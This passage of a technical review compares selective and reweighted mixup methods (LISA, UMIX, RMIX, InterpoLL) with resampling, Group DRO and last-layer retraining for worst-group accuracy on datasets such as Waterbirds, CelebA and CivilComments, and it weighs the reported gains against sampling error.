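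Under the first rule, a blend of two landbirds keeps the label "landbird", but its background is part land and part water. Land's share of the background is λ or 1 − λ. LISA draws λ from Beta(2, 2), which is symmetric, so land's share has the same distribution for landbirds and waterbirds, with an average of one half. Under the second rule, the background is all land or all water, and the waterbird share of the label averages one half on either. The correlation between background and label is therefore zero within each rule's blends, compared with 0.87 in the original images and in plain mixup's blends.

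### LISA's results and theory

The table compares LISA's worst-group accuracy with that of two methods that give more influence to small groups without any mixing.

| Dataset | Upweighting | Group DRO | LISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 88.0% | 90.6% | 89.2% |
| CelebA | 83.3% | 87.2% | 89.3% |
| CivilComments | 69.2% | 70.0% | 72.6% |

LISA is far ahead of ERM, but its lead over these two methods is much smaller. On Waterbirds, all three are within sampling error of each other. On CelebA, LISA beats upweighting by 6.0 points, or about 1.7 standard deviations. Like the ERM results, the upweighting results for the two image datasets seem to come from the 2019 paper by Sagawa and colleagues, so differences in training settings could explain part of the gap.

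LISA's advantage over ERM disappeared when Yao and colleagues made the groups equal in size. LISA then scored 87.1% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA, about the same as ERM. They conclude that LISA works by removing spurious correlations, not by adding variety to the training data. But the result fits equally well with LISA working by balancing the groups, since choosing pairs cannot improve the proportions of groups that are already balanced.

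They analyze a linear classifier fitted by least squares to four normally distributed groups. Unlike Welfert and colleagues, who later used the same setting, they do not assume that the class and attribute differences are perpendicular. Each minority group has a share α below one quarter. The class means differ by Δ for both attribute values, so a classifier that ignores the attribute should depend only on Δ. ERM relies on Δ̃, the difference between the overall class means, which also includes much of the attribute's effect when the minority groups are small.

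Yao and colleagues prove that if Δ and Δ̃ point in different enough directions, LISA has lower worst-group error than ERM and plain mixup. This holds for any mixture of the two rules, up to an error term of order p log(n)/n + p/(αn) for n examples and p features.

The theorem also limits how far apart the classes can be. With λ from Beta(2, 2), it requires

‖Δ̃‖² + ‖Δ̃‖ ‖Δ‖ ≤ 1.2

where the lengths are in standard deviations of the noise. The overall class means can then be at most 1.1 standard deviations apart. If the minority groups are very small, ERM misclassifies at least 29% of even the majority examples under this condition, whereas its average error on Waterbirds is about 3%. LISA may well have an advantage outside these conditions too, since they are sufficient but not necessary. A bigger limitation is that the theorem does not compare LISA with upweighting or resampling, which matched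 selective mixup in the analysis by Welfert and colleagues.

### How pairing changes the group proportions

Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2024), in *Selective Mixup Helps with Distribution Shifts, But Not (Only) because of Mixup*, pointed out that a pairing rule also changes how often the model sees each class and group. In Waterbirds, for example, 77% of the training images are landbirds and 23% are waterbirds. If every pair has to join two different classes, each pair contains one landbird and one waterbird, so landbirds make up 50% of the images in the pairs.

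The same calculation gives 50% for any two-class dataset, because a class with share p has a share of 1 − p among the partners. With more classes, the shares move towards equality without reaching it. For example, 60%, 30% and 10% become about 46%, 39% and 15%.

The next table gives the proportions that follow from this reasoning for the four Waterbirds groups. The proportions Teney and colleagues measured during training are within two percentage points of these.

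| Partner | Landbirds on land | Landbirds on water | Waterbirds on water | Waterbirds on land |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any image | 73.0% | 3.8% | 22.0% | 1.2% |
| Different label | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% |
| Same label, different background | 38.4% | 38.4% | 11.6% | 11.6% |
| Same background, different label | 37.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 37.1% |

Requiring only that paired images have different labels balances the classes but leaves 95% of each kind of bird on its usual background. Both of LISA's rules remove the correlation between bird and background from the selected images, before any blending. The same-background rule raises the share of waterbirds on land from 1.2% to 37.1%. Each of the 56 images in that group then appears about 32 times in 4,795 draws, compared with 21 times if every group has an equal chance.

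The LISA paper is unclear about how the method draws the first example of each pair. In the pseudocode, the example comes from the whole training set, but according to an appendix, each step draws a batch from every group. If those batches are the same size, LISA is equal-chance sampling combined with mixing.

### The same pairs without mixing

To separate the effect of resampling from that of mixing, Teney and colleagues added a control that earlier studies had omitted. It selects the same pairs as selective mixup but leaves the examples unblended, then drops half of them at random so that the batch size stays the same. Any difference between ERM and this control comes from resampling, and any further difference with selective mixup comes from mixing.

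They had noticed that published results varied considerably even for supposedly identical methods, so they reran everything in one code base with nine random starts per method. All runs used early stopping.

On Waterbirds, plain mixup had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM. The best version of selective mixup paired images with the same background and different labels, but it did no better than sampling the four groups with equal probability. The pairing rules also ranked similarly whether or not the paired images were mixed. Teney and colleagues conclude that the best version succeeded entirely because of resampling. Most of these runs trained only a linear classifier on the fixed outputs of a pretrained ResNet-50. Such a classifier is less able to memorise images, so mixing has less memorisation to prevent. However, a few methods were also tested by fine-tuning the whole network, and the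 results were similar.

The results on CivilComments are similar. The best pairing rule joined comments that mention the same identity but have different labels. This rule did even better without mixing, and none of the many variants beat drawing the groups with equal probability. The paper's conclusion lists CivilComments among the datasets where mixing is useful, which is hard to reconcile with these results.

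Yao and colleagues, by contrast, used only the opposite rule on CivilComments and reported a 3.4-point lead over upweighting. Their language model was larger, which might have affected the result. Teney and colleagues do not compare their scores directly with published ones, partly because they found unexplained constants in LISA's code.

Mixing did help on the yearbook dataset, where the task is to classify portraits as male or female. The test portraits are from later years than the training portraits, and performance is measured by accuracy in the worst time period. Mixing pairs from the same class clearly beat ERM, even though choosing such pairs leaves all class and group proportions unchanged and so has no resampling effect. Without mixing, the only pairing rules that helped were those that required the two examples to come from different classes. The best result came from sampling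 the classes with equal probability and mixing within each class.

One of LISA's own results also supports same-class mixing. On RxRx1, a dataset of cell images with 1,139 classes, Yao and colleagues mixed images of the same class regardless of attribute. Accuracy was 31.9%, compared with 29.9% for ERM and 26.5% for plain mixup, and resampling cannot explain the gain. But RxRx1 is used to test models on new experimental batches, so the result provides little evidence about minority groups.

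On a dataset of arXiv preprint titles in 172 subject categories, resampling and mixing both helped. Plain mixup beat ERM, as did the pairing rules without mixing, and selective mixup appeared to combine the two gains. Sampling all categories equally hurt performance badly, because the test proportions are closer to the training proportions than to equal ones. Teney and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as the sampled class proportions came closer to those of the test set. They then trained a model on data resampled to match the test proportions exactly, which a developer could not normally do, and its accuracy was close to this trend.

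The last dataset, MIMIC-Readmission, uses hospital records to predict whether a patient will be readmitted within 15 days. The larger class makes up 78.2% of the training data and 66.5% of the test data. One of the best methods drew the first example of each pair from a class-balanced sample and the second from the whole training set, so the larger class made up 64.3% of the examples. Blending the two examples in each pair, rather than leaving them separate, made almost no difference. All the scores were in the fifties, and chance is 50, so this dataset is a weak test of any method.

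In the abstract of a preprint with the same title, Teney, Wang and Abbasnejad (2023) wrote that resampling explains "much" of the improvement in earlier work. In the conference version they wrote "some", which fits the yearbook and arXiv results better.

### When the test data are less balanced

Moving towards equal proportions should help if the test data are more balanced than the training data. Teney and colleagues found such a shift in all five datasets, counting worst-group accuracy as a balanced test because it gives every group equal importance. They predicted that selective mixup would hurt if the shift were reversed. To test this, they swapped the earlier and later yearbook portraits, which made the test data less balanced than the training data. The methods that had helped on the original dataset now lowered accuracy.

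This failure matters less if the aim is to protect worst-group accuracy, which does not depend on how common each group is at test time. But a developer who cares about average accuracy needs to know which way the group proportions are likely to change.

### Mixing minority and majority examples in language models

Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, applied pair selection to language models without using group labels. Like JTT, their method, InterpoLL, treats the examples that a first model misclassifies as the minority. The main model converts each text into a list of numbers z. During training, InterpoLL replaces the list for each majority example i with

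(1 − λ) z_i + λ z_j

where j is a random minority example with the same label. It draws λ uniformly between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always supplies at least half of the blend. Minority examples stay unmixed.

The main tests covered three tasks that involve comparing two pieces of text, such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. On test sets where common shortcuts fail, InterpoLL had an average accuracy of 67.1%, compared with 63.2% for Group DRO, 62.2% for JTT and 50.7% for ERM. On ordinary held-out data, its accuracy was 87.4%, close to ERM's 87.8%. On the minority in CivilComments, InterpoLL had an accuracy of 73.9%, compared with 69.5% for Group DRO. The gains over ERM persisted in larger models. With the 3-billion-parameter T5-3B, average accuracy on five test sets rose from 70.8% to 77.3%.

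InterpoLL also changes the proportions. If 10% of a class's examples are in the minority, they supply 10% + 90% × 25% = 32.5% of the content of the lists that the model trains on. Group DRO and JTT also give minority examples more influence, so their lower scores suggest that rebalancing doesn't fully explain InterpoLL's results, but the three methods rebalance by different amounts. A control like the one by Teney and colleagues would replace each majority example with its minority partner a quarter of the time, which gives the same average proportions without blending.

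Rebalancing without mixing has remained competitive in more recent work on text. Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, evaluated methods for cases where the link between a document's source and its label changes after training. For instance, most of a hospital's notes in the training data might mention drug abuse, while only the usual share of its later notes do. Their toolkit contains 19 methods, including plain mixup and LISA. They found that removing the correlation between source and label from the training data was still a strong baseline.

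### The control for reweighted mixup

Reweighted mixup changes the group proportions through its weights, so it also needs to be compared with a control that doesn't mix examples. In UMIX, σ is the share of steps that mix examples, and setting it to 0 leaves ordinary importance weighting with the same weights. If UMIX did better than this version after equally thorough tuning, mixing would explain the difference. The weights would explain the whole gain over ERM if the two did equally well.

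Han and colleagues claim more specifically that mixing keeps the weights effective throughout training. Testing this requires runs with weights alone, mixing alone, both, and neither. If they are right, mixing should help more with weights than without them, especially in runs that continue long after early stopping would have ended them.

Yao and colleagues provide the closest evidence apart from RMIX's own ablation, which the next section covers. They report worst-group accuracy for all four combinations of plain mixup and simple upweighting of small groups. Besides the three familiar datasets, they used a version of CMNIST in which a digit's colour matches its class 80% of the time in training.

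| Dataset | ERM | Plain mixup | Upweighting | Upweighting and plain mixup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CMNIST | 0.0% | 3.1% | 66.0% | 71.8% |
| Waterbirds | 63.7% | 56.2% | 88.0% | 85.6% |
| CelebA | 47.8% | 46.4% | 83.3% | 88.0% |
| CivilComments | 56.0% | 67.2% | 69.2% | 66.1% |

Upweighting alone gives most or all of the gain over ERM on every dataset. Adding mixup to upweighting raises accuracy on two datasets and lowers it on the other two. Mixup does better with upweighting than without it on CMNIST, Waterbirds and CelebA, as the claim implies, but does worse with it on CivilComments. On Waterbirds and CelebA, adding mixup to upweighting changes accuracy by only about 1.3 standard deviations each, and the upweighting results there probably come from another paper.

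The 5.8-point gain on CMNIST is more reliable because the test set has 20,000 images. However, a quarter of the CMNIST labels are deliberately wrong. Mixup makes wrong labels harder to memorise, so it might have helped for that reason, whether or not it kept the weights effective.

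## How robust are models trained with reweighted mixup?

Han and colleagues tested RMIX on five datasets. On four, it had the highest worst-group accuracy of the methods they compared. On Camelyon17, where they report only average accuracy, it came second by 0.1 points. RMIX beats ERM by a wide margin, but it usually beats the best competing method by only about a point, and balancing the groups without mixing achieves most of the improvement over ERM.

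### Results on five datasets

Han and colleagues trained each model three times, or ten times on Camelyon17. The table gives worst-group accuracy with its standard deviation across runs, followed by average accuracy. Every method except ERM, JTT and UMIX trains with group labels. CGD, a 2022 method, weights the groups to lower the average training loss as quickly as possible.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
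|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.7 ± 1.9 / 97.0 | 47.8 ± 3.7 / 94.9 | 56.0 ± 3.6 / 92.2 |
| JTT | 86.0 / 93.6 | 81.1 / 88.0 | 67.4 ± 0.5 / 90.7 |
| UMIX | 90.0 ± 1.1 / 93.0 | 85.3 ± 4.1 / 90.1 | 70.1 ± 0.9 / 90.6 |
| Group DRO | 90.6 ± 1.1 / 91.8 | 87.2 ± 1.6 / 92.1 | 70.0 ± 2.0 / 89.9 |
| CGD | 88.9 ± 0.8 / 91.3 | 90.0 ± 0.8 / 92.5 | 69.1 ± 1.9 / 89.6 |
| RMIX | 91.6 ± 0.2 / 93.5 | 90.6 ± 0.6 / 91.3 | 73.3 ± 0.3 / 90.6 |

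UMIX beat JTT by 4.0 points on Waterbirds, 4.2 on CelebA and 2.7 on CivilComments. The CelebA lead is the least certain, because it amounts to seven or eight photographs in a group of about 180 and UMIX's runs had a standard deviation of 4.1 points. The Waterbirds lead is about two standard deviations of sampling error, and it shrinks to 3.3 points if we use the 86.7% that *Just Train Twice* reports for JTT.

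The CivilComments comparison is the fairest of the three because Han and colleagues reran JTT, whose original experiments on that dataset used a different language model. The lead is large compared with the spread between runs. However, if the smallest group makes up the same share of the test set as of the training set, it has only about 500 test comments, and sampling alone gives its measured accuracy a standard deviation of about 2 points.

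The 2022 and 2023 papers give the same UMIX scores to the last digit, so the UMIX row comes from one set of experiments and the later paper does not replicate the earlier one.

RMIX led its closest competitor by 1.0 points on Waterbirds (Group DRO), 0.6 on CelebA (CGD) and 0.7 on CivilComments (LISA). The CelebA lead amounts to about one photograph. Three runs also give only a rough idea of the spread. If results are normally distributed across runs, a measured standard deviation of 0.6 points is compatible with a true value from 0.3 to 3.8.

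In FMoW, a harder task, the model sorts satellite images into 62 types of building or land use. The groups are five regions of the world, the smallest with about 2% of the training images. RMIX reached 38.2% ± 1.7 accuracy in the worst region, compared with 35.5% for LISA and 32.3% for ERM. This is its largest lead over the best competitor, but its average accuracy was lower than ERM's, at 49.5% compared with 53.0%.

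On Camelyon17, average accuracy was 70.3% ± 6.4 for ERM, 75.1% ± 5.9 for UMIX and 77.0% ± 5.5 for RMIX. With ten runs each, the standard errors are about 2 points, so UMIX's lead over ERM is less certain than RMIX's. Within-group mixup, which has no importance weights, reached 75.5%. The improvement on hospitals not seen in training may therefore come mostly from mixing rather than from the weights.

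### How large a shift makes up for the lost average accuracy?

RMIX has lower average accuracy than ERM on every dataset with groups. Among 1,000 CelebA photographs in the training proportions, about nine show blond men. RMIX classifies roughly four more of the blond men correctly than ERM does, but it makes about 40 more errors on everyone else. ERM is the better choice for a developer who expects the proportions to stay the same and cares only about the total number of errors.

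The balance changes as the minority group grows. If a group has share s and the other groups keep their relative proportions, the average error is s times the error on that group plus (1 − s) times the error on the rest. The error on the rest follows from the reported averages if the worst group is the same for both methods and the averages weight groups by their training proportions.

| Dataset | Growing group | ERM error, group / rest | RMIX error, group / rest | Share in training | Share at which the average errors are equal |
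|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 36.3% / 2.6% | 8.4% / 6.5% | 1.2% | 12% |
| CelebA | Blond men | 52.2% / 4.7% | 9.4% / 8.7% | 0.9% | 8.5% |

RMIX would make fewer errors overall than ERM only if the minority group became about ten times as common. Beyond that point, its advantage grows quickly. If blond men made up half of the photographs, ERM would misclassify about 28% of all photographs and RMIX about 9%.

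Some applications should count some errors more than others. Han and colleagues compare ERM to Jeremy Bentham's principle of the greatest good for the greatest number, and weighting methods to John Rawls's view that a just society maximises the welfare of its worst-off group. They leave UMIX's users to decide which idea of fairness applies.

### Group balancing with and without mixing

Han and colleagues ran an ablation to find out which parts of RMIX matter, comparing it with ERM, two kinds of mixup, and importance weighting alone. Weighting alone reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.0% ± 1.3 on Waterbirds, 83.3% ± 2.8 on CelebA and 69.2% ± 0.9 on CivilComments.

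| Dataset | Gain from ERM to weighting alone | Further gain to RMIX | Weighting's share of the total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 24.3 points | 3.6 points | 87% |
| CelebA | 35.5 points | 7.3 points | 83% |
| CivilComments | 13.2 points | 4.1 points | 76% |

The further gains are about two standard deviations of sampling error on the image datasets and about one and a half on CivilComments. All three datasets improved, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the gains.

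How much of the gain is attributed to mixup and how much to reweighting depends on which is added first. On CivilComments, plain mixup gains 11.2 points over ERM, and RMIX gains only 6.1 more. On Waterbirds, plain mixup is worse than ERM, so if mixup is added first, all of the gain would be attributed to the weights.

The "weighting alone" baseline also differs from RMIX in its balancing method, the influence of each group and the training settings, as well as in its lack of mixing. Its worst-group scores match the upweighting scores that Yao and colleagues report, which on the image datasets probably come from equal-chance sampling in the 2019 Group DRO paper.

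Another comparison shows how much these other changes can matter. Yao and colleagues also combined upweighting with plain mixup, using the same type of blending on each dataset as RMIX. RMIX scores 6.0 points higher than this combination on Waterbirds, 2.6 on CelebA and 7.2 on CivilComments. On Waterbirds and CivilComments, this difference between two versions of balanced mixup is larger than the gain attributed to mixing in the ablation.

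The ablation better supports UMIX as a way to train without group labels. UMIX scored 2.0, 2.0 and 0.9 points higher than "weighting alone", which needs those labels. All three differences are within sampling error, but matching that baseline without labelling the training data is still useful. UMIX did use group labels on the validation set for model selection.

### Differences in settings and tuning

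Han and colleagues did not run most of the strongest competitors in these comparisons. To evaluate UMIX, they took the results for ERM, Group DRO, LISA and both kinds of mixup from Yao and colleagues, and the JTT results on the image datasets from *Just Train Twice*. They did run focal loss, which reduces the loss on examples the model already classifies confidently, and four methods that keep moving weight to the examples with the highest current loss. The best of these five reached 77.2% on Waterbirds, 78.4% on CelebA and 64.2% on CivilComments, well below UMIX. But methods that weight examples by their current loss are weak baselines, because the examples they upweight keep changing.

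Han and colleagues say that they tuned all approaches with an automatic search, but this can only be true of the methods they ran. UMIX also has more settings to tune than most methods. Besides the learning rate and the L2 penalty, the search can adjust the first network's settings, which epochs count towards the score, the size of the weights and two mixing constants. The test images are separate from the validation images, so a lucky validation score does not carry over to the test results. But a wide search guided by group labels can still find better settings than a narrow one.

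On Waterbirds, UMIX's weight decay of 1 may have kept the importance weights effective even without mixing, as a similar penalty did for Group DRO. Group DRO scored 90.6% in the comparison, close to what Sagawa and colleagues achieved with that penalty and their adjustment for group size. If that score is the right control, mixing adds about one point, which is less than the sampling error.

This explanation does not fit CelebA, where UMIX's main network had a weight decay of only 0.0001. Early stopping could have kept the weights effective there, because Han and colleagues kept the epoch with the best validation result. Group DRO with early stopping reached 88.3% in the 2019 experiments, 2.3 points below RMIX, a difference of about four photographs.

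Han and colleagues argue that mixing keeps the weights effective until the end of training, but the reported accuracies are limited evidence for this because they come from whichever epoch did best on validation data. A method whose benefit disappeared after that epoch could have had the same scores.

The type of blending also varies between datasets. On Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments, Han and colleagues used the same types as Yao and colleagues did for plain mixup, so there is no sign that they chose them to favour RMIX. But a developer with a new dataset would also have to choose a type, and the results do not show how much that choice matters.

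### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2023) introduced a simpler approach, deep feature reweighting (DFR). It keeps every layer of an ERM-trained network except the last, then fits a new last layer on a small set with equal numbers of examples from each group. If the network already represents both the bird and the background, the new layer only has to learn which of the two to use.

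*Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025) lists results for a version of DFR that appears to reuse the training data for this second step. On Waterbirds, this version had a worst-group accuracy of 90.2% ± 0.8 and an average accuracy of 97.0% ± 0.3. RMIX's worst-group accuracy is 1.4 points higher, which is within sampling error, but its average is 3.5 points lower. DFR thus protected the minority on this dataset with almost no loss of accuracy on the majority.

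The same version did worse on CelebA, with 80.7% ± 2.4 on the worst group and 90.6% on average. The data used in the second step may explain this. In *Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization*, Pan, Wang and colleagues (2026) fitted the last layer on held-out data and obtained 87.5% ± 1.3. A network that has memorised its training images can represent them in ways that do not carry over to new images, and fitting the last layer on held-out images avoids that problem.

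Pan and colleagues also tested three related methods on CelebA. Group-robust Sample Reweighting, which learns its weights from a small labelled set, reached 85.7% ± 2.6, SELF reached 82.6%, and AFR reached 80.7%. UMIX's 85.3% is within this range, and RMIX's 90.6% is above it. The experiments used different code and settings, so the three-point gap between RMIX and DFR could easily change in a direct comparison.

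Last-layer retraining (DFR) also takes less compute than UMIX. On Waterbirds, UMIX trains a first network for about 100 epochs to compute its scores, then trains a second for up to 300. DFR trains one network and fits one linear layer. Resampling the groups during ordinary training is simpler still. Pan and colleagues describe it as a simple and effective baseline, citing a 2022 comparison by Idrissi and colleagues.

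### When the minority group itself changes

Subpopulation shift assumes that the examples within each group keep the same distribution. With 56 training images, a group can easily look different in later data, even if nothing in the world has changed. Jo and colleagues tested this by changing the contents of one minority group between training and test:

- On Waterbirds, the waterbirds on land were all waterfowl in training and all seabirds at test.
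- On CelebA, the blond men had no glasses in training and wore glasses at test.
- On CMNIST, the coloured digits, the images in one minority group were upright in training and rotated by 90° at test.

They compared their own extension of Group DRO with Group DRO, LISA, DFR and PDE, which starts from a balanced set of examples and gradually adds more. The table gives worst-group accuracy on the original test data, followed by accuracy on the changed data, averaged over three runs.

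| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO | 90.6% → 91.7% | 89.3% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 65.9% |
| LISA | 89.2% → 79.1% | 89.3% → 60.6% | 73.3% → 42.9% |
| DFR | 90.2% → 89.2% | 80.7% → 50.3% | 59.8% → 28.0% |
| PDE | 90.3% → 84.4% | 91.0% → 56.3% | 72.6% → 65.3% |
| Jo and colleagues' method | 90.8% → 93.7% | 90.4% → 72.1% | 73.6% → 71.8% |

On CelebA, all four existing methods lost about 30 points or more because of glasses. Their average accuracy didn't reflect these losses, staying between 90% and 93%. The exact losses are uncertain, since blond men with glasses are probably few and PDE's runs had a standard deviation of 11.2 points. But sampling error is unlikely to explain such large drops in every method.

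Jo and colleagues did not test UMIX or RMIX. LISA is the most similar method in the table, and its results are discouraging. Mixing might have helped on Waterbirds, because the change affected only the birds on land. LISA blends these images with images of waterbirds on water, some of which are presumably seabirds, so the blends should show parts of seabirds against land. LISA still lost 10.1 points, while Group DRO lost none. UMIX could behave differently because it draws mixing partners from the whole training set and weights the mixed examples.

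Jo and colleagues' own method also trains on altered examples, but it alters them in a different way from mixup. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pick a group at random, then an example from it.
2. Take the example's features, the numbers that the network passes to its last layer.
3. Move the features in the direction that raises the loss most, by at most ε/√n_g, where n_g is the size of the group and ε is a tuned constant.
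4. Update the group's weight and the model as Group DRO does, using the loss at the new position.

Jo and colleagues' method looks for the small change to the data that raises the loss most, whereas mixup moves an example towards another training example regardless of the effect on the loss. The method lets the smallest Waterbirds group move 7.9 times as far as the largest, because its few images are the least reliable guide to what the group looks like. The distance is proportional to 1/√n_g, which RMIX also uses to set how much each group counts. On the altered CelebA data, the method beat the best existing one by 11.5 points, though it still scored 18.3 points lower than on the original data. Jo and colleagues also designed the altered datasets, with this kind of failure in mind.

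Two methods in the table unexpectedly improved on Waterbirds when the group changed. Jo and colleagues trace this to label errors in the original dataset, where three landbird species are labeled "waterbird". Correcting the labels raised Group DRO's worst-group accuracy on the unchanged groups from 90.6% to 94.1%. This 3.5-point gain is about as large as RMIX's gain over weighting alone.

These errors could affect UMIX in particular, because it tends to give mislabelled images high weights. A landbird on land that is mislabelled "waterbird" is also counted in the smallest group, waterbirds on land. UMIX's Waterbirds score may therefore partly reflect how well it fits wrong labels, and leads of one or two points on the uncorrected dataset mean little.

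### Which proportions should the training data have?

Importance weights need a target, and equal groups are the usual choice. Pan and colleagues asked whether other proportions work as well. In their model, each input has a core feature that depends on the label and a spurious feature that depends on the background, both with normally distributed noise. The numbers m₁ and m₂ measure how clearly each feature separates its two values. For a linear classifier with offset b that gives the spurious feature τ times the weight of the core feature, the accuracy on a group is

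Φ((m₁ + s τ m₂ + y b) / √(m₁ + τ² m₂))

where Φ is the normal distribution function, y is the label (+1 or −1), and s is +1 if the background agrees with the label and −1 if it doesn't. (The formula in the paper omits a factor of y, which would put the accuracy of half the groups below 50% even after balanced training.)

With m₁ = m₂ = 2, a classifier that ignores the background (τ = 0, b = 0) is 92.1% accurate on every group. With τ = 0.5, accuracy rises to 97.1% on the majority groups but falls to 73.6% on the minority groups. The training proportions determine which τ and b give the best accuracy on the training data.

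Pan and colleagues calculated the result for 49³ = 117,649 sets of proportions and tested each on balanced data. Equal groups gave 92.1%, and the best tenth of the sets gave at least 91.8%. Many of these sets are far from equal. Under the model, this is because the background carries no information about the label when the two classes are equally common and the background is split the same way within both, so the best classifier ignores it. For example, a training set with 45% landbirds on land, 45% waterbirds on land and 5% of each bird on water meets this condition.

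This helps to explain why Teney and colleagues did about as well by pairing Waterbirds images that have the same background but different labels as by sampling the groups equally. Their pairing leaves the groups unequal in size, but waterbirds and landbirds then each appear on land 74% of the time.

It also makes RMIX's unusual weights look more reasonable. With C = 35.4, landbirds on land supply about 35% of the total weight in Waterbirds, landbirds on water 14%, waterbirds on water 17% and waterbirds on land 35%. Landbirds and waterbirds therefore have nearly equal weight, and land backgrounds make up 72% of the weight for landbirds and 67% for waterbirds. Han and colleagues do not report their value of C, so this only shows that the formula can remove most of the correlation between bird type and background.

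The model assumes there is enough data to find the best classifier for the chosen proportions, so it doesn't account for memorisation. Pan and colleagues therefore trained real networks on 343 sets of proportions for each of four datasets, including artificial versions of Waterbirds and subsets of CelebA and CivilComments. Many unequal sets performed as well as equal groups, and some did better. Luck probably explains part of the improvement, because the best of 343 noisy measurements tends to be too high.

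They also used the model to decide which data to collect next. Their method calculates how a small change in each proportion would affect accuracy on balanced data, then changes the proportions in the direction that improves accuracy fastest. Starting from three unbalanced training sets, it improved accuracy faster than moving straight towards equal groups. They chose these starting points because the theory predicted a large advantage there, so the average advantage is probably smaller.

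In their resampling experiment on one artificial Waterbirds set of 9,000 images, discarding majority examples worked far better than repeating minority examples. Worst-group accuracy was 37.6% without resampling. Repeating minority examples gave 36.6% when the groups were made equal and 54.1% when they were set to the proportions calculated by their method. Discarding majority examples gave 83.7% and 84.8%, respectively. One would expect this pattern if the network memorises repeated images.

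In the same experiment, Pan and colleagues report that discarding examples until the groups are equal in size gives an average accuracy of 77.7% over the four groups and a worst-group accuracy of 83.7%. One of these numbers must be wrong, because the average cannot be lower than the worst group's accuracy. The large improvement they report in the average, from 77.7% to 90.1%, is therefore unreliable.

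### New data sources and larger models

Worst-group accuracy describes the extreme case in which only the hardest group remains. Tan and colleagues built their toolkit to test the cases in between, for text that comes from several sources. They measure the link between source and label as

log α = ln(P(Y = 1 | source 1) / P(Y = 1 | source 0))

If 60% of one hospital's notes mention drug abuse and 20% of another's do, log α is ln 3 ≈ 1.1. It is 0 when the rates are equal and −1.1 when the two hospitals swap rates. The toolkit draws training and test sets with chosen values of log α, so researchers can see how accuracy changes as the shift grows.

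Tan and colleagues treat this as a different problem from subpopulation shift because the rate of the label within each source changes. But if a group is defined by both label and source, the two problems are the same, since the proportions of the four groups change. Reweighted mixup should therefore suit this problem, but the toolkit does not include UMIX or RMIX. It does cover JTT, Group DRO and DFR.

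The toolkit also draws each training batch equally from all sources for every method it tests. This balances the sources but doesn't remove the link between source and label. In the hospital example, half of each batch would come from each hospital, but a model could still learn that notes from the first are three times as likely to mention drug abuse.

Han and colleagues used ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 and DistilBERT, all small by current standards, and left large pretrained models to future work. Pan and colleagues still used ResNet-50 and BERT for their main experiments in 2026. Korakakis and colleagues found gains from mixing minority and majority examples in a language model with 3 billion parameters, but their method has no importance weights, so their results cannot show whether weighting mixed examples would still matter in a model of that size, which may fit a small fine-tuning set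 within a few epochs.
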